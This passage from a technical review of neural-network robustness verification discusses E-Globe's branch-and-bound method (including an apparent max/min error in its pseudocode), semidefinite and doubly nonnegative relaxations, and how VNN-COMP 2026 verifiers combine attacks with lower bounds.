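| Printed update, $\max\{-0.3,\ 0.1,\ -0.3\}$ | 0.1 | 0.1 |

The gap is now zero, so the loop ends. The lower bound is positive, so the pseudocode returns "Safe". But the adversarial example at $x = -1$ lies in the half whose bound was −0.3. Taking the minimum instead would keep the lower bound at −0.3 and the gap at 0.4, so the search would continue.

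The correct update sets the global lower bound to the smallest lower bound among the subproblems still to be split. Finding the value of $f^*$, rather than just a yes-or-no answer, requires also including the subproblems set aside as safe. If one of those has a bound of 0.2 and all the others are above 0.7, the best lower bound proved for the whole problem is 0.2.

The error may be confined to the pseudocode. In the paper's line-by-line description, the update uses all remaining subdomains, which doesn't match the printed formula but would fit a minimum. The preprint's record lists no later version that corrects the formula. Li and colleagues promise to release their code, which would show the rule they implemented. Until then, anyone implementing E-Globe from the paper should replace the maximum with a minimum.

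### Reusing the parent's solution

Fixing one neuron replaces a single product constraint in the complementarity problem with linear equations. According to Li and colleagues, this changes the matrix in IPOPT's linear system by a matrix of rank at most 4. Because this change is small, the old solution and its multipliers should be a good starting point for the new problem, and E-Globe passes them on through the warm-start option described earlier.

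The implementation section describes only this transfer of starting values. It doesn't mention updating an existing factorization of the matrix, which would make each iteration faster, so the time saved probably comes from needing fewer iterations. The two- to fivefold speedup reported earlier was measured only over the first five rounds of splitting on one case. The paper's introduction mentions a speedup of up to an order of magnitude, which this measurement doesn't show.

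### Choosing the next neuron

Choosing a good neuron to split can save thousands of subproblems. E-Globe starts from an existing rule called filtered smart branching. The rule first scores every unstable neuron quickly and keeps a few candidates, then computes a quick lower bound for each candidate split and picks the split with the largest expected gain.

E-Globe adds a term for agreement with the local solution:

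$$s_a(\mathcal C_i) = s(\mathcal C_i) + \lambda\,\frac{n_m}{n} .$$

Here $s$ is the existing score, $n$ is the number of unstable neurons, and $n_m$ is the number whose on/off state in subproblem $\mathcal C_i$ matches the activation pattern IPOPT found. The idea is that the local solution is often close to $f^*$, so its pattern indicates where the worst input lies. With 40 unstable neurons and $\lambda = 0.1$, one more match adds 0.0025 to the score.

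Every split produces one half that agrees with the local solution on the chosen neuron and one that doesn't, and the paper doesn't explain which half the score uses. A misleading pattern can slow the search, but its bounds remain valid.

### Results on one hard case

Li and colleagues tested the whole verifier on one CIFAR-10 instance, number 42, for which the MIP took more than 2,000 seconds. The first local solves came close to $f^*$, so almost all the later progress came from the lower bound. The extra branching term raised the lower bound faster than the standard rule did, with $\lambda = 0.1$ working best. The difference became clear after about 200 rounds and leveled off after 500.

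The paper reports a speedup over the MIP of two to three orders of magnitude for $\varepsilon$ from 0.01 to 1, growing quickly with $\varepsilon$. The comparison seems to use the MIP's time to the exact minimum, but a MIP solver can also stop early at a chosen gap. A fair test would give both methods the same tolerance. The paper also lists α,β-CROWN, a leading verifier built on the same bounds, as a baseline but reports no running times for it.

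A tolerance of 1 is also less useful than one of 0.01. If the upper bound is greater than $\varepsilon$ and the gap is at most $\varepsilon$, the lower bound is positive and the input is safe. If the upper bound is 0.6 and the gap is 1, $f^*$ may be anywhere between −0.4 and 0.6.

This is why Li and colleagues call their method formally incomplete. A complete verifier decides every instance if it has enough time, but E-Globe may stop with zero still between its two bounds, because the gap has reached $\varepsilon$ or the iterations have run out. They add that it handles nearly all instances in practice, but one instance is too few to support this claim.

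### Lower bounds from the same equations

The complementarity equations can also produce the lower bound. If the vector $v = (1, x, p, q)$ holds all the variables, the matrix $V = vv^\top$ contains every product of two variables. The constraint $p_jq_j = 0$ then sets a single entry of $V$ to zero, so it is linear in $V$. The only difficult constraint left is that $V$ must be the product of one vector with itself.

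Semidefinite relaxations, such as the one by Raghunathan and colleagues, replace this requirement with the weaker one that $V$ be positive semidefinite, meaning that $y^\top V y \ge 0$ for every vector $y$. The problem becomes convex, and its minimum is a lower bound on $f^*$. But some entries of $V$ may now be negative, even though they stand for products of nonnegative numbers such as $p_1p_2$. The doubly nonnegative relaxation splits any input that can be negative into two nonnegative parts, then also requires every entry of $V$ to be nonnegative.

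A still stronger condition is that $V = BB^\top$ for some matrix $B$ without negative entries. Brown and colleagues proved that this version is exact, but it is NP-hard to solve. The minima are therefore ordered as

$$f^* = f_{\text{exact cone}} \ge f_{\text{doubly nonnegative}} \ge f_{\text{semidefinite}} .$$

The matrix $V$ quickly becomes large. For an MNIST network with 784 inputs and 100 unstable neurons, it has about 485,000 distinct entries. In *(DNN)²*, published in August 2026, Zhang and colleagues reduce the size by writing $V = YY^\top$, where $Y$ has only two columns. They then give the resulting problem to the local solver KNITRO.

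A local solver may return a local minimum of the relaxed problem that lies above the relaxation's true minimum, and possibly above $f^*$, so its value can't be used as a lower bound without a proof that the minimum is global. The proof needs multipliers that make a certain matrix positive semidefinite. As with complementarity constraints, the multipliers aren't unique, and those the solver returns may fail this test even at a global minimum. Zhang and colleagues therefore search all valid multipliers for a set that passes.

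They tested random networks with two inputs, 100 for each architecture:

- On networks with one hidden layer of ten neurons, the method matched the exact minimum in 95% of cases.
- Across all architectures, the doubly nonnegative relaxation was exact in all but two cases, and the local solver found the relaxation's global minimum in 84% to 100% of cases, depending on the architecture.
- The test never certified a solution that wasn't global. In 0.075% of cases, it ran out of time although the bound was right.

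The certificate search is a semidefinite problem as large as the one the factorization avoids, and Zhang and colleagues leave a faster version to future work. Their scaling test omits this step and uses artificial networks with all weights equal to 1 and a single allowed input. On these networks, the standard solver ran out of memory at 11 hidden layers of 11 neurons, while the time to solve the factorized problem grew roughly linearly. Whether the relaxation stays this tight on larger, trained networks is still unknown.

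A similar-sounding method starts from a convex problem. Bunel, Hinder and colleagues (2020), in *An efficient nonconvex reformulation of stagewise convex optimization problems*, take a relaxation in which each neuron's output may lie anywhere between a lower curve $\mu$ and an upper curve $\eta$, and write it as

$$\hat z = (1-\theta)\,\mu + \theta\,\eta, \qquad 0 \le \theta \le 1 .$$

The variables are now the input and one $\theta$ per neuron, subject only to simple constraints, so PGD can solve the problem. Every local minimum is global, except at degenerate points, which a modified version of the algorithm avoids. Each step also yields a certified lower bound through duality. The underlying problem is convex, and the nonconvex form is used only to solve it faster, unlike the complementarity problem, which is nonconvex because the network is.

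For a ReLU network, $\mu$ can be the ReLU itself. Holding every $\theta$ at zero then gives the real network, and the method becomes an ordinary gradient attack, as Bunel and colleagues point out. The method is used to compute the lower bound when $\theta$ is free to vary.

On CIFAR-10 networks with up to 46,912 hidden units, the solver was 3 to 50 times as fast as a specialized earlier method and gave tighter bounds. On the largest ReLU network it needed five iterations on average, but the average bound on the adversarial objective was still about 1.5 million, far too loose to certify anything. This looseness comes from the relaxation, so a faster solver would not remove it.

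### Attacks in leading verifiers

Verifiers usually try a quick attack before they compute lower bounds. The annual VNN-COMP competition gives each tool a network, a property and a time limit, and the tool must either prove the property or return a counterexample. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) includes descriptions of the 13 tools. SuperSimple runs PGD first and then CROWN and α-CROWN. NNV first tests a fixed number of sampled inputs, n2v includes a PGD attack, and Agate runs an attack and a bounding method in parallel.

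The entries for the top four tools (α,β-CROWN, Vibecheck, PyRAT and NeuralSAT) describe bounds and splitting but not attacks, although α,β-CROWN does include the branch-and-bound attack discussed earlier. No entry mentions a local solver for complementarity constraints. The closest is SobolBox, which treats the network as a black box and refines promising samples with a local optimizer.

SuperSimple is a deliberately minimal baseline, so its results show how much a plain attack can solve. The table covers the 16 main-track benchmarks on which it solved at least one instance.

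| | SuperSimple | α,β-CROWN |
|---|---|---|
| Counterexamples found | 1,007 | 1,087 |
| Properties proved | 544 | 1,607 |

PGD found 93% as many counterexamples as the winner, but bounds without splitting proved only a third as many properties as the winner did. Better lower bounds therefore matter far more than better attacks on most of these benchmarks.

SoundnessBench is an exception. The α,β-CROWN team designed some of its instances to contain counterexamples that PGD has trouble finding. SuperSimple found none of them, PyRAT 7, NeuralSAT 13, n2v 14, Vibecheck 39 and α,β-CROWN 45. A local solver on the complementarity encoding could help most on such instances, but nobody seems to have tried it on them.

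A solver's answer would also have to pass a strict check. In 2026 the organizers ran every submitted input through a reference program and stopped accepting inputs even slightly outside the allowed set. IPOPT slightly widens the bounds, so an input taken straight from it could fail this check without the projection in step 7 of the procedure. If the output missed the required condition by at most 0.0001, the tool still got full points, but its answer didn't count against a tool that had proved the property. A correct answer earns 10 points and a wrong one loses 150.

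### What a better upper bound saves

On an unsafe instance, a negative upper bound ends the search immediately. If the first attack fails, the verifier may have to split many neurons before an attack succeeds on a subproblem, or it may run out of time. A local solve of a few seconds adds little time by comparison.

On a safe instance, no upper bound can be negative, and a tighter upper bound doesn't help a verifier that only has to answer yes or no, because it must still prove a positive lower bound for every subproblem. In the two-neuron tree above, a local solve that starts at $(-0.5, 0)$ stops immediately with an upper bound of 2.5, because both neurons are off and the margin is constant near that point. Lowering the bound to 0.5 would not shorten the proof of safety, which takes the same two splits either way.

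The better upper bound does matter to someone who wants to know the value of $f^*$. After the two splits the lower bound is 0.5, so an upper bound of 2.5 leaves a gap of 2, while one of 0.5 leaves none. The search can also discard any subproblem whose lower bound is above $\bar u - \varepsilon$, since nothing in it can improve on the best input found so far by more than $\varepsilon$. A lower $\bar u$ lets the search discard more subproblems. Strong and colleagues built a search for the optimum into the verifier Marabou because asking repeated yes-or-no questions with different thresholds makes the verifier repeat much of its work.

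An interval can also be informative when a verifier fails to decide a property. Kaulen ran α,β-CROWN on 60,000 properties of six networks trained to be easy to certify, with a limit of 1,000 seconds per property, and 2,994 (5%) timed out. For those, a lower bound of −0.01 and an upper bound of 0.02 would locate the optimal value much more precisely than bounds of −5 and 3.
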